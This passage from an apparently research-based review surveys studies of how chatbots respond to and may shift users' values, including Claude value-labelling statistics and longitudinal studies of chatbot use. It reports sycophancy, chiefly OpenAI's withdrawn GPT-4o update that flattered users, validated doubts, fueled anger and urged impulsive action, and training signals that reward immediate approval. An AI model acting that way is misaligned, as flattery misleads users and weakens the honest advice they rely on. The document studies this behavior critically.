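Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, measured how Claude responds when people express their values. They started with 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers relied more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then classified each conversation by how the chatbot treated the user's values. In *reframing*, for example, the chatbot acknowledged the person's concern but suggested another way of looking at it.

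| Response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

When people expressed values, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time. The classification doesn't show how often it also worked out what those values imply, as Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor would. Reframing is closer to what theorists mean by reflection, and it was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Claude strongly resisted people's values mostly when they tried to get harmful or prohibited content, such as hacking techniques, so these cases provide little evidence of how it handles questions on which reasonable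 people disagree.

Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive responses, but in only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. Either good advice or flattery might explain this, and the researchers say they can't yet tell which. Their method also doesn't record whether the user or Claude expressed the value first.

Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the value labels accurate, but they were checking labels a model had already chosen. Sachdeva and van Nuenen later compared a model's labels with a human judge's on 100 explanations of moral verdicts, using a shortened version of the same list of values. The model chose up to five values for each explanation. Its agreement with the human judge was 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical choices, or roughly three or four shared values out of five. People may accept a model's labels much more often than they would choose the same ones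 themselves.

### Training on immediate approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update made several changes, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

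Before the release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI thought each change might have played a part and said its assessment was early.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could help with advice people come to regret, but it would help less when people remain satisfied because they still believe something false.

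Sharma and colleagues tested whether training of this kind rewards a model for taking over people's judgments. They used a preference model, a model that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 requests written to invite a chatbot to take over the person's judgment, the preference model chose the best of up to 32 answers. The answers it chose were about as likely to do this as the answers in general. This is less worrying than the users' ratings might suggest, but training with such a model wouldn't remove the behavior either.

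### Weeks and months of use

These records mostly treat each conversation separately, and a single conversation can give the wrong impression of a person. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who raises depressive thoughts ten times. Within one conversation, this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly conversations it may indicate a serious problem. The paper also lists gradual changes in people's goals and values among the effects that researchers can detect only over long periods.

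The field data published in 2026 mostly describe how people's *use* of chatbots changes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which uses conversation histories donated by 300 people, found that over time people asked ChatGPT more questions about health and mental health, and more of them came to treat it as a companion. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares users of Bing Copilot with those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most changes were small, and they rarely matched across the two groups. For instance, Copilot users narrowed their range of uses by about 10–30%, while the less active WildChat users broadened theirs.

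In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), people kept bringing new kinds of requests to the chatbot, but after a few sessions they settled on two to four ways of phrasing them. Their early conversations were also closely associated with how they used the chatbot later. The early conversations may have shaped the later ones, which would be path dependence, or people may have differed from the start and stayed that way.

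*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study that is partly an experiment, comes closest to showing that preferences changed over weeks. The researchers worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people for 28 days. Participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes a day, some about personal matters, some about impersonal ones and some about whatever they liked. When the conversations turned personal, people's preferences for whom to talk to about personal issues shifted from other people toward AI.

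In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only participants who had chosen the chatbot rated its support above a human's. But talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had originally wanted a person.

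People wanted something more after trying it, which seems to fit the acquaintance condition, but each participant tried only one of the two options. A month of daily conversations with a sympathetic person might have shifted their preferences the other way. A fairer test would have the same participants try both, in either order.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial with repeated sessions, participants felt increasingly close to the chatbot and told it more about themselves. The trial can't show whether the closeness led to the disclosure or the reverse, but both changes could give a chatbot more influence over someone's values in later conversations than in the first.

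### What the same person would otherwise have wanted

Researchers can attribute a change in values to a conversation when they run an experiment, as Teng, Zhong and colleagues did in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), but not from records of ordinary use, which have no comparison group. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose during 2025, particularly after May, but they couldn't determine why. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

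The same difficulty arises with individuals. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave their partner and then leaves may have been about to leave anyway. Claude's influence is the difference between what they now want and what they would have wanted after talking to a friend or sleeping on it instead. Transcripts don't record what they would have wanted, however accurately a model classifies what they wrote.

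Controlled trials can estimate this difference on average, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that they usually last only weeks, that participants drop out, and that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Chatbot companies could combine the advantages of controlled trials and records of real conversations. OpenAI already gives some users a new model before everyone else and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. It could choose those users at random and ask both groups, with their consent, what they value and whether they stand by the decisions they made with the chatbot's help. It would need to ask again months later and keep the two groups on different versions until then. A difference between the groups would show that the model version had affected people's values, even though they had chosen their own questions.
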